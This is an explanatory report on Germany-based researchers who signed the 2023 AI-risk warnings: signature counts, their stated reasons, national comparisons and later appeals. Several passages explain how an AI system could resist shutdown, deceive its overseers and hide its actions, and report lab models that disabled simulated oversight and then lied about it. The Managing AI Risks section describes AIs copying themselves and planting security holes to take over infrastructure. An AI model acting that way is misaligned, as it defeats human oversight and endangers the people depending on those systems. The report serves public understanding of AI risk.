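# German and Germany-based researchers who endorsed warnings of catastrophic AI risk

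## The 2023 warnings and the organisation of AI research in Germany

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations in the United States published warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and invited researchers to sign them. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an open letter asking for a halt of at least six months in the training of the most powerful AI systems (the Pause letter). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (the Extinction statement). A small number of researchers from Germany's large and well-funded research community signed one or both.

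The main questions are who signed, what reasons they gave, how colleagues and the press received them, and why so few others joined. An endorser here is a researcher who signed a warning of catastrophic AI risk or argued in public that the risk is serious. Germany-based means working at an institution or company in Germany, regardless of nationality. For example, the Future of Life Institute's May 2023 copy of the Pause letter lists Hector Geffner as a professor at RWTH Aachen University.

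### What the two documents asked for

FLI staff wrote the Pause letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that everyone else first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures; there were 27,565 by 5 May and 31,810 by August 2026. Nearly nine in ten signatories had therefore signed within about six weeks.

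In its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI describes AI companies as caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand or reliably control. It asks four questions, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". FLI argues that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions alone.

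The demand is specific. All AI labs should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date, and the stop should be public, verifiable and include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted a good deal that would take far longer than six months:

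- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and a system of audits and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

Nobody had a measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, with a threshold above which the pause would apply. It also stressed that the request was narrow. Ordinary AI research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and only a very small group of developers would have had to stop. No German company belonged to that group in 2023, so professors at German universities who signed were asking other people to halt their work.

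The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its footnotes include both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass humans, and a well-known critique of the harms of existing language models. A person could sign out of worry about disinformation or jobs without giving much thought to a machine takeover, and FLI acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. No leading lab paused, and when the six months ended, FLI turned to calling for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

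The signatories of the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work against pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a list of names would let them see how many others share it. In *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle pointed out that CAIS had not described the risks, proposed any way to reduce them or named anyone responsible for doing so.

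The Extinction statement's brevity allowed more people to agree with it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, but none of them is among the prominent signatories that FLI printed under the Pause letter, which called for a pause that would have stopped their own training runs. Bengio and Russell signed both. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety said that its statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, whereas FLI had called for a particular policy on a clear time frame. Signing the Extinction statement is therefore better evidence than signing the Pause letter that someone takes extinction seriously, though it is very poor evidence of which policies they support.

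In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures establish only that certain people hold a view. CAIS did check that the names were real, confirming each signatory by email or personal contact. FLI's letter leaked on social media before publication, and some people maliciously added names that did not belong there. FLI then improved its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

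### Loss of control, and why a system might resist correction

Both warnings use terms that were unfamiliar to most readers in 2023. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system that acts against their interests.

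Loss of control is the most contested of these terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues compared such definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) and found that some writers have superintelligence in mind, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most of this literature never defines control, and that humanity could lose control without any machine gaining it. FLI's phrase about losing control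 "of our civilization" is broad enough to include that case as well.

The argument for taking the danger seriously starts from how developers build AI systems. They train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict the result. The system may therefore pursue a goal that nobody intended. This can happen when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system can also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

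In a weak system this is a bug, and somebody fixes it. But a system that can plan well would have reason to prevent people from switching it off or retraining it, because either would make almost any goal harder to reach. This would be true even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. Giving its overseers false information, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown would all be ways to pursue the goal it already had, and none of them would require malice or consciousness.

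Bengio's version of the argument, which DW summarised in May 2023, is broader. The first danger he gave was a malicious person instructing an AI to do harm. He also included subgoals that a system adopts on the way to a target and that turn out to be too harmful, and he thought that something like evolutionary pressure might eventually favour AI systems that behave selfishly.

Besides a motive, the system would need the skill to evade monitoring, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. It would also need an opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or an energy grid. Companies under competitive pressure may provide one by granting broad permissions and spending less on safeguards. Many sceptics reject the argument at this point, since someone can accept all the earlier steps, including that the system has the wrong goals, and still think extinction implausible. According to the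 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

In later laboratory work relevant to the dispute, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about it when confronted. The instruction strongly encouraged this behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do unprompted. People who signed in the spring of 2023 had only the argument, some simpler experiments like the one with the coin, and their surprise at GPT-4.

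### Where AI research happens in Germany

Germany has no counterpart to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its AI research is spread over many public institutions. The federal government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018 to strengthen the country's position in international competition. The overview *Artificial Intelligence* from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) lists 500 million euros a year in the budgets for 2019 to 2021 and another two billion from a stimulus package in 2020. The *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2026* (2026), a federal report on research policy, keeps the emphasis on competition and lists AI among six technologies in which Germany wants to lead.

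Six "competence centres" form the core of the system. Five are based at universities and have received permanent funding since July 2022, with up to 50 million euros a year from the federal government. The sixth, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), is a research company that says it receives up to 11 million euros a year in federal project money. The sites below come from an older flyer by the Network of National Centres of Excellence for AI Research, and the representing bodies come from the DFKI website.

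| Centre | Representing body | Main sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIFOLD | Technische Universität Berlin | Berlin |
| MCML | Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München | Munich |
| Lamarr Institute | Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | Dortmund, Bonn, Sankt Augustin |
| ScaDS.AI | Technische Universität Dresden | Dresden, Leipzig |
| Tübingen AI Center | University of Tübingen | Tübingen |
| DFKI | DFKI | Saarbrücken, Kaiserslautern, Bremen, Berlin and others |

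Outside the universities, the Max Planck Society runs institutes for basic research, including the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and Stuttgart. Fraunhofer institutes do applied work, often with industry, and the Helmholtz Association runs large research centres. Many machine-learning researchers also belong to ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of groups across Europe with its own institute in Tübingen. These affiliations overlap a great deal. One person can hold a university chair, work in a competence centre and belong to ELLIS, so counting endorsers by institution can count the same person twice.

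The state has also recruited abroad. The Humboldt professorship, which KIT's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship* describes as Germany's most highly endowed international research award, brings leading researchers working abroad to German universities. It is worth five million euros for experimental work and 3.5 million for theoretical work. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation planned up to 30 additional professorships in AI by 2024, and by the BMBF's count this scheme and other programmes had produced as many as 150 new professors since 2018. Geffner holds one of the Humboldt chairs. Researchers recruited this way may have formed their views on AI risk before they came to Germany.

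Industry plays a smaller part in developing large models. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up, was the best-known German company in the field, but it had already stopped competing to build large language models when the Canadian company Cohere moved to take it over (The Decoder, *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*). Fortune (2026) reported the plan in April 2026, along with a $600 million commitment from the Schwarz Group, a German retail group and major Aleph Alpha shareholder. The two companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September, still subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined firm will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI*).

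### The Science Media Center and the available evidence

When AI risk makes headlines in Germany, journalists get many of their comments from researchers through the Science Media Center (SMC), a non-profit in Cologne that opened in 2015 on the model of a centre in London. *Wissenschaftskommunikation* (2024), by the German parliament's research service, describes how SMC staff follow public debate, decide where journalists need expert assessment, and ask researchers with proven expertise for statements, drawing on contacts with more than 1,000 of them. When an American laboratory announced a fusion breakthrough in December 2022, the SMC published comments from three German research institutions the same day.

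The centre also holds online press briefings where journalists question several experts. The private Klaus Tschira Foundation is by far its largest funder. Companies, universities, research organisations and media houses give smaller amounts. In *We forge lasting ties*, the SMC states that no funder can influence its choice of topics or researchers.

The SMC emails comments to accredited journalists before putting them on its website, and the journalists need not credit it as the source, as the centre explains in *Guidance in the sea of knowledge*. Five newspapers quoting the same sceptical professor may therefore have taken the quote from the same email. The SMC chooses whom to ask by expertise and scientific recognition, so a set of its statements is not a poll of the field. The parliamentary service notes that scholars have studied whether the centre steers which topics and sources science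 desks pick.

Other evidence has different gaps. Signature lists show who signed what, within the limits of each organisation's checks, but not why. Interviews and essays give reasons, but only for endorsers who chose to explain themselves or whom a journalist asked. In recorded debates, opponents answer each other directly, though the organisers pick the speakers. The programmes of research groups show whether concern led to work, but people can work on AI safety without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Surveys reach researchers who never volunteered an opinion, and funding records show what the state paid people to study, but neither can explain why a particular professor didn't sign a letter.

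## Signature lists: who in Germany signed

By October 2024, 18 people at institutions or companies in Germany had signed the Extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists nine of them as "AI Scientists" and nine as "Other Notable Figures". The AI scientists are eight professors and the chief technology officer of a business software company.

| AI scientist | Field | Institution | On the list by 31 May 2023 | Also on the Pause letter |
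| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank Hutter | Machine learning | University of Freiburg | yes | yes |
| Abhinav Valada | Robotics | University of Freiburg | no | no record |
| Holger Hoos | Artificial intelligence | RWTH Aachen, Leiden | yes | yes |
| Hector Geffner | AI planning | RWTH Aachen | no | yes |
| Ansgar Steland | Stochastics | RWTH Aachen | yes | no record |
| Sven Behnke | Autonomous systems | University of Bonn | no | no record |
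| André Platzer | AI, formal verification | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | no | no record |
| Joachim Weickert | Mathematics, computer science | Saarland University | yes | yes |
| Gregor Joeris | Business software | SERgroup | no | no record |

The copy of the list that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had online on 31 May 2023, the day after publication, has only four of the nine names. The other five may also have signed early, because CAIS warns of a delay before a name appears and the list has no dates. Platzer, for example, may have signed in the first week or a year later.

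Names can also come off the list. The British peer Des Browne was on it on 31 May 2023 but was gone by October 2024. All the names from Germany in the first copy were still listed then.

The second group is much more mixed.

| Other figure | Field or role | Institution | On the list by 31 May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Rainey | Evolutionary biology | Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology | no |
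| Martin Lercher | Computer science | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf | no |
| Stefan Tai | Computer science | TU Berlin | no |
| Götz Neuneck | Physics | Federation of German Scientists | no |
| Huw Price | Philosophy | University of Bonn (emeritus) | yes |
| Stefan Heinemann | Ethics | FOM University of Applied Sciences | no |
| Ronald Freytag | Psychology | Berlin | yes |
| Torsten Reil | Co-chief executive | Helsing | no |
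| Brent Goff | Chief news anchor | DW News | no |

CAIS sorted signatories into the groups loosely. It lists Steland, who works on the mathematics of random processes, as an AI scientist, but not Tai, a professor of computer science. Counting Tai and Lercher as AI scientists would raise the number of AI academics from eight to ten. The comparison with other countries below uses CAIS's labels, because reclassifying people in only one country would distort it.

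The 22-word statement committed its signatories to little. Reil's company, Helsing, develops AI for armed forces, and nothing in the statement would have required Helsing to change what it does.

No director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is on the October 2024 list, including Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the best-known machine-learning researchers in Germany. Rainey is the only signatory who gave a Max Planck institute as an affiliation, and his institute studies evolution. None of the AI scientists on the list were from the University of Tübingen or the two large Munich universities, although Tübingen and Munich each have one of the six national competence centres. The signatories were established professors, but most were not from the places that the federal government had built up as the core of German AI research.

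### Names on the Pause letter

The Pause letter is harder to search. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) page displays a running total but loads the names only when a visitor opens the full list, so an archived copy can preserve the total without the names. A blog post from the letter's first days, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), reproduces 1,377 entries, including a few duplicates. That is about 4 per cent of the eventual 31,810, so any count of Germans from this copy is a minimum.

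The copy contains 13 professors at German universities. Six of them work in computing:

- Frank Hutter and Josif Grabocka (Freiburg)
- Hector Geffner and Gerhard Lakemeyer (RWTH Aachen)
- Markus Krötzsch (TU Dresden)
- Joachim Weickert (Saarland).

The other seven are a linguist, Harald Baayen (Tübingen); two psychologists, Thomas Wallis (TU Darmstadt) and Alexander Schütz (Marburg); two law professors, Silja Voeneky (Freiburg) and Georgios Gounalakis (Marburg); and two physicists, Jens Niemeyer (Göttingen) and Götz Neuneck (Hamburg, emeritus). The entries from non-professors include a group leader at the Jülich research centre, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, a few students and Patrick van der Smagt of Volkswagen.

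These names are somewhat uncertain because the copy dates from when pranksters were adding people who had never signed. A newsletter, Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News*, matches the blog for nine of the 13 professors, but both reproduced FLI's list, so the match only confirms that they copied it correctly. The Extinction statement is a better check because CAIS confirmed its signatories individually, and Hutter, Geffner, Weickert and Neuneck also appear on it. Lakemeyer, Krötzsch and Grabocka lack this second confirmation, though nothing suggests that their entries are false.

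The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now checks signatures more carefully. It says every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed.

Hoos, one of the most prominent AI professors in Germany, discussed his signature in the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*. He is missing from the blog's early copy of the list, so someone relying on its 1,377 entries would have concluded that he had not signed.

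At least 11 AI professors in Germany signed one or both letters: the eight on the Extinction statement, plus Lakemeyer, Krötzsch and Grabocka. Seven of the 11 worked at two universities, four in Aachen and three in Freiburg. Colleagues may have forwarded the letters to one another, or one person's signature may have made it easier for the next to sign, so the 11 probably didn't all decide independently.

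These 11 would be about 7 per cent of the up to 150 new AI professors the research ministry has counted since 2018. Their share of the whole field is lower, because it also includes everyone appointed earlier or by other means.

Three of the eight AI academics on the Extinction statement (Hoos, Geffner and Platzer) hold Humboldt professorships in AI. FAU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) recommendations for the German government* lists 19 such professors behind a set of proposals from September 2023. If that is roughly the size of the group, about 16 per cent of it signed the statement.

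The first two of the seven recommendations in the Humboldt Foundation's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023) concern funding for a broad range of AI research and Germany's technological independence. The professors at the meeting in Aachen adopted all seven unanimously. Signing a warning about extinction evidently did not set anyone apart from colleagues who wanted Germany to do more AI research.

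### What a signature reveals about a person's views

People who signed the Extinction statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who thinks the risk is zero or negligible couldn't agree to that, but someone with almost any other estimate could. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to sign, since 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. A signatory who puts the chance at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent would still disagree about much else, including whether anyone should build such systems.

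The statement also has no date in it. Hutter and Steland could have signed with danger in five years in mind, or in fifty.

A signature on the Pause letter shows support for its policy, but alone it is weak evidence that the signer feared a loss of control. A blogger who signed it wrote in Science Surf's *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023) that some other people "may have signed for other reasons". For example, a law professor might have wanted time for regulation, and a linguist might have been thinking about machine-made text.

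The people who signed both letters are a better guide. Hutter, Hoos, Geffner and Weickert accepted the claim about extinction and also backed a concrete demand that would have slowed the leading companies down. Neuneck and Price, who work outside the field, did the same. A short list of academics in Germany who took the danger seriously in 2023 would start with these six, though the signature lists don't record their reasons.

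A missing name is even harder to interpret. Schölkopf may firmly disagree with the warnings, but he may equally dislike open letters, object to the comparison with nuclear war, or not have read an invitation to sign. Readers of these lists can't tell a professor who privately puts the risk at 5 per cent and never signs anything from one who thinks the whole idea is absurd.

Affiliations are a smaller problem, but they affect any count by country. Price signed the Extinction statement as an emeritus professor in Bonn and the Pause letter as an emeritus professor in Cambridge, so he counts as based in Germany on one list and in the UK on the other. Affiliations also reflect where people worked when they signed. David Krueger was at Cambridge and Edith Elkind at Oxford on the Extinction statement, but by the time they signed a later appeal, Krueger was in Montreal and Elkind was at Northwestern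 University in the United States. The lists do not record nationality, so German researchers working abroad cannot be identified in any of these figures.

### Germany compared with four other countries

Eight AI academics is a small number for a large country, but the Extinction statement was in English, came from an American organisation and drew heavily on American and British networks. Comparing Germany with other countries outside the United States helps show whether it was unusual.

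For each country, the table counts people whom CAIS labelled AI scientists and whose first-named employer was a university or public research organisation there. Hoos named a German employer first, so he counts for Germany and not for the Netherlands. The rule leaves out three people who named a British university second, such as David Silver of Google DeepMind and University College London.

| Country | 31 May 2023 | October 2024 | Per 10 million inhabitants, October 2024 | Size of AI faculty, relative to Germany's, at which the signing rates would be equal |
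| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 20 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Canada | 14 | 19 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| France | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The ideal divisor would be the number of AI academics in each country, but that number depends heavily on who qualifies. CAIS's labels, for example, include an Aachen statistician but exclude a Berlin computer scientist. Population (about 84, 69, 41, 68 and 18 million, in the order of the table) is a cruder divisor, but everyone counts it the same way.

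The last column shows how large each country's AI faculty would have to be for its academics to have signed at the same rate as Germany's. The United Kingdom would need two and a half times as many AI academics as Germany, or about three times as many per inhabitant. Canada, with half of Germany's population, would need nearly five times as many per inhabitant. Gaps of that size are hard to believe, even though both countries are strong in AI research and Canada built up the field early. British and Canadian AI academics therefore very likely signed at a higher rate than German ones, even without an exact figure for the size of each faculty.

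Germany does not look unusual beside France and the Netherlands. France has four-fifths of Germany's population and less than half as many signatories. The Netherlands has one, Robert Duin of Delft. Counting Hoos there as well would make two and put the country slightly ahead of Germany per inhabitant. On this evidence, Germany's apparent reluctance looks more like a difference between English-speaking countries and parts of continental Europe than something peculiar to Germany, but three continental countries are too few to establish that.

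The small numbers also limit what readers can conclude from the table. If Germany and France had equally large AI faculties, and every academic was equally likely to sign and decided alone, chance would produce a German lead of 8 to 3 or more about one time in nine. A British lead of 20 to 8 or more would occur about once in 56 times, so it is more convincing evidence of a real difference.

But academics did not decide independently of one another. Ten of the 19 Canadian signatories were at the University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton, the first name on the statement, is an emeritus professor. Six of the 20 British signatories were at Oxford. When colleagues influence one another, large gaps between countries arise by chance more often than the calculation suggests. Without the University of Toronto, Canada would have nine signatories, one more than Germany but still about twice as many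 per inhabitant.

German academics were not especially slow to sign. Their number doubled between the day after publication and October 2024, while the number of British academics who had signed nearly doubled. The Canadian number started high and grew by about a third.

### The lists of 2025 and 2026

Later appeals help show whether the German signatories of 2023 formed a lasting group. The clearest evidence comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits that AI developers and users must not cross. This demand is less drastic than a halt to training, and people can support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. By May 2026, the call's *Individual Signatories* list included seven computing academics from Germany, two of them retired or former chairholders.

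| Computing academic | Position | Earlier signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin Lercher | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf | Extinction statement |
| Martin Mauve | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, director of its AI and data science centre | no record |
| Katharina Morik | Co-founder of the Lamarr Institute, former AI chair at TU Dortmund | no record |
| Gerard de Melo | University of Potsdam | no record |
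| Marco Caccamo | TU Munich | no record |
| Vincent Heuveline | Heidelberg University, chief information officer | no record |
| H. Siegfried Stiehl | University of Hamburg (retired) | no record |

Price also signed again, this time from Cambridge. Neither Joeris nor any of the 11 AI professors from the two 2023 letters is on this list. Hutter, Hoos, Geffner and Weickert had signed both of those letters but did not sign this milder one.

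None of the eight AI academics in Germany who signed the Extinction statement is among the individual signatories of the Red Lines call, but the figures do not support the conclusion that they changed their minds. Only five of the 20 British AI academics on the Extinction statement signed the Red Lines call individually, and two of the 19 Canadians. At that rate, one or two of the eight in Germany would have signed, and there is about a one in five chance that none would. Some may have tired of open letters or not heard of the later one.

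The new names matter more because they come from parts of the German AI establishment that the 2023 letters had largely missed. Morik helped found one of the six national competence centres, Mauve directs a university centre for AI, and Caccamo is at one of the two Munich universities that had no AI scientist on the Extinction statement. Because the call asks for less, the new signatures are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than Hutter's or Weickert's. All six show that some computing professors in Germany support international limits on AI, but not that more of them now fear extinction.

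Other signatories from Germany included Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher at TU Dortmund; Bertram Lomfeld, a professor of law and philosophy at the Free University of Berlin; Sharon Macdonald of Humboldt University; a doctoral student in machine learning in Saarbrücken; and a postdoctoral researcher in Cologne. Three Heidelberg professors, including a scholar of Slavic studies, appear consecutively on the list, followed by a doctoral student from a Max Planck graduate school. This suggests that they signed through word of mouth, as people in Aachen and Freiburg may have.

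FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, dated 22 September 2025, goes much further than the Red Lines call. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed at launch. By August 2026, 134,015 people had signed, more than four times as many as signed the Pause letter.

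Such a total is a poor measure of support among researchers in Germany. At that size, the list is closer to a public petition than to a register of expert opinion, and adding a hundred German professors would raise the total by less than 0.1 per cent. FLI's overview of its open letters gives no breakdown by country or profession, so individual names are the only useful evidence here.

PauseAI campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe. Its German website promotes an appeal to an AI summit. The page, *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent loss of control over AI"), proposes achieving this stop through an international agreement.

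Several of the German quotations that PauseAI displays in support call for red lines, a ban on autonomous weapons or binding international rules. None of these requires a general halt, so the quotations are more moderate than PauseAI's own demand. PauseAI's page also links to a German-language appeal but doesn't name its signatories, so it doesn't show that any of the professors from 2023 have joined a campaign in Germany. Such an appeal could be a better test of opinion among researchers in Germany than an English-language letter from the United States, because more of them would presumably come across it.

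## Interviews and essays: the reasons endorsers gave

Holger Hoos, the AI professor at RWTH Aachen who signed both 2023 letters, explained his support for the Pause letter in an interview with the Humboldt Foundation, which funds his chair. He wanted to use the six-month pause to find the weaknesses of existing systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. Asked whether six months was long enough, given that the EU had already spent two years on its AI Act, Hoos said he would have liked more time for debate but thought it unrealistic to hold the technology back for that long. He valued the letter for starting a public argument about whether to let such technology "run wild", and he did not mention extinction in the interview.

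### Hoos on corporate control and a European AI centre

Most of the interview is about who owns the technology. Microsoft and Google led the field almost alone, and Hoos thought it bad for a few profit-driven American corporations to control something so important. Smaller European firms would have to buy from them. He wanted the EU to invest public money in AI, as the public sector had done in sequencing the human genome, by building a large research centre. This "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would cost about 10 billion euros, twenty times what the German federal budget set aside for AI in each year from 2019 to 2021, but Hoos pointed out that the EU had found such sums during the pandemic.

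He compared the plan to Airbus, which most experts had expected to fail against Boeing. The centre would be open to researchers worldwide, and companies of all sizes would benefit from its expertise. With that kind of investment, he thought, Europe could soon have publicly developed language models able to compete with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

This seems a little odd from someone who endorsed a letter asking for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The two positions are compatible, since a European model as good as GPT-4 would have stayed just within the limit, and a halt by the leading developers would have given everyone else time to catch up. Hoos didn't make that argument himself, and someone who read only this interview could easily take him for an advocate of European industrial policy who saw a good opportunity to promote it.

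When he talked about safety, he meant product safety. He argued that code written with AI has to be as free of errors as possible, because faulty software creates security holes and costs money, and he wanted public authorities to take responsibility for this. The concern is real, but it has little to do with loss of control, because a program can be full of bugs without pursuing any goal of its own.

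Hoos made the case for the same centre to Georg Scholl in *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, another interview for the foundation. The interview does not mention ChatGPT or the Pause letter, and his reasons are again mostly about competition. He said universities were losing their best people to industry, which could offer more data and computing power. Canada, where he had worked for 20 years, had become an AI power on a modest budget by putting much of the money into basic research. A big European laboratory, he argued, would attract talent and make headlines in New York and Hong Kong. The dangers he named were the loss of privacy and the construction of lethal autonomous weapons.

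However, these interviews are poor evidence that Hoos was unconcerned about extinction. In the one about the Pause letter, three of the seven questions were about Europe's position and none was about AI systems escaping human control. A research foundation that brings scientists to Germany has an obvious interest in Europe's position. By 31 May 2023 Hoos had also signed the Extinction statement, and annoyance at Microsoft and Google is unlikely to have been his reason. He probably had several reasons for endorsing the warnings, and these interviewers asked about some of them.

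### Hutter and *Managing AI Risks*

Frank Hutter, the machine-learning professor in Freiburg, also signed both letters. His profile page at Science Media Center Germany, *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, lists one contribution, a statement on the risks of current AI research from 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the Pause letter. The centre filed it under ethics, language models and general artificial intelligence, but these labels don't show his opinion.

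Hutter gave much more detail in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper he wrote with Bengio, Hinton and 21 others in October 2023. It sets out how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe and what companies and governments should do about it. Hutter was the only author at a German institution. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with one more author. By then Hutter also listed the ELLIS Institute Tübingen as an affiliation.

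The argument starts with the speed of progress. According to the *Science* version, investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If the three trends are independent, they multiply to a roughly tenfold yearly increase in the effective computing power behind the best models. Technology companies had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. The authors saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level and thought people must take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas within the current decade or the next.

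They also expected AI to speed up its own development by helping to write programs, collect data and design chips. Hutter has spent his career on a modest version of this feedback, though a tool that picks good settings for a model is a long way from a machine that redesigns itself. His laboratory automates the manual tasks that machine learning usually requires of human experts, according to *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, a profile by the Freiburg research cluster CIBSS. The aim is to make the technology available to people without that expertise.

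The next step concerns autonomous systems, which can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not built to be autonomous, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. An autonomous system might pursue a bad goal because a malicious person gave it one, or by accident, because its reward was flawed or it was in an unfamiliar situation.

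Bengio and colleagues then describe two ways people could lose control. In the first, the system acts against people. It could win their trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers, as computer worms have done for decades. AI assistants were already writing a large share of the world's computer code, so a later system could plant security holes and use them to take over the computers behind banks, supply chains or armies.

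Humans could also lose control gradually, without any plot. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that keeps paying people to check its decisions may lose out to one that doesn't. Governments and armed forces face the same pressure. They could hand over one important role after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until nobody can take them back. The authors considered human extinction a possible outcome in either case.

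The limits of present systems are a weaker objection to the second route, because it depends mainly on competition between people. The authors acknowledged that the first route requires an AI to pursue these strategies "with sufficient skill". They did not estimate how likely that is, although many sceptics reject this step. As evidence, they cited precedents, such as worms and the misuse of reward signals, and trends that they extrapolated.

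One of the paper's two main demands is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By the authors' estimate in the *Science* version, only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Germany's federal government gives the five university competence centres up to 50 million euros a year between them, so a third would be nearly 17 million.

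The other demand is for regulation of the few most powerful systems, with low-risk academic research left largely alone. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require or prepare for:

- registration of advanced systems, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers
- access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development, including to its inner workings
- legal liability for harm that developers could have foreseen and prevented
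- licences for exceptionally capable systems, limits on their autonomy, and a halt to their development if they show worrying abilities.

Until such laws existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if a system turned out to have a particular dangerous ability.

Developers would also have to show in advance that their plans keep the risks acceptable. In aviation and medical technology, companies do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that an independent expert can check. The authors wanted the burden of proof on developers because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. A system that fails to break into a computer in one test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training.

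Under these measures, strict rules would take effect automatically if AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, whereas the Pause letter called for an immediate halt. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive could support the same law, because a developer of weak systems could easily show that they are safe.

The paper's text changed along with its title between October 2023 and May 2024. The first version said that advanced autonomous systems *will* pose unprecedented problems of control, and the second that they *may soon* do so. The second version also dropped a flat statement that no one knew how to align AI reliably with complex values. Its policy section is longer and more specific, and adds safety cases and automatic triggers. The warning became stronger in one small respect. The first version said that some failures, such as a system feigning obedience,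 had been seen "only in theoretical models", while the second referred to theory *or lab experiments*.

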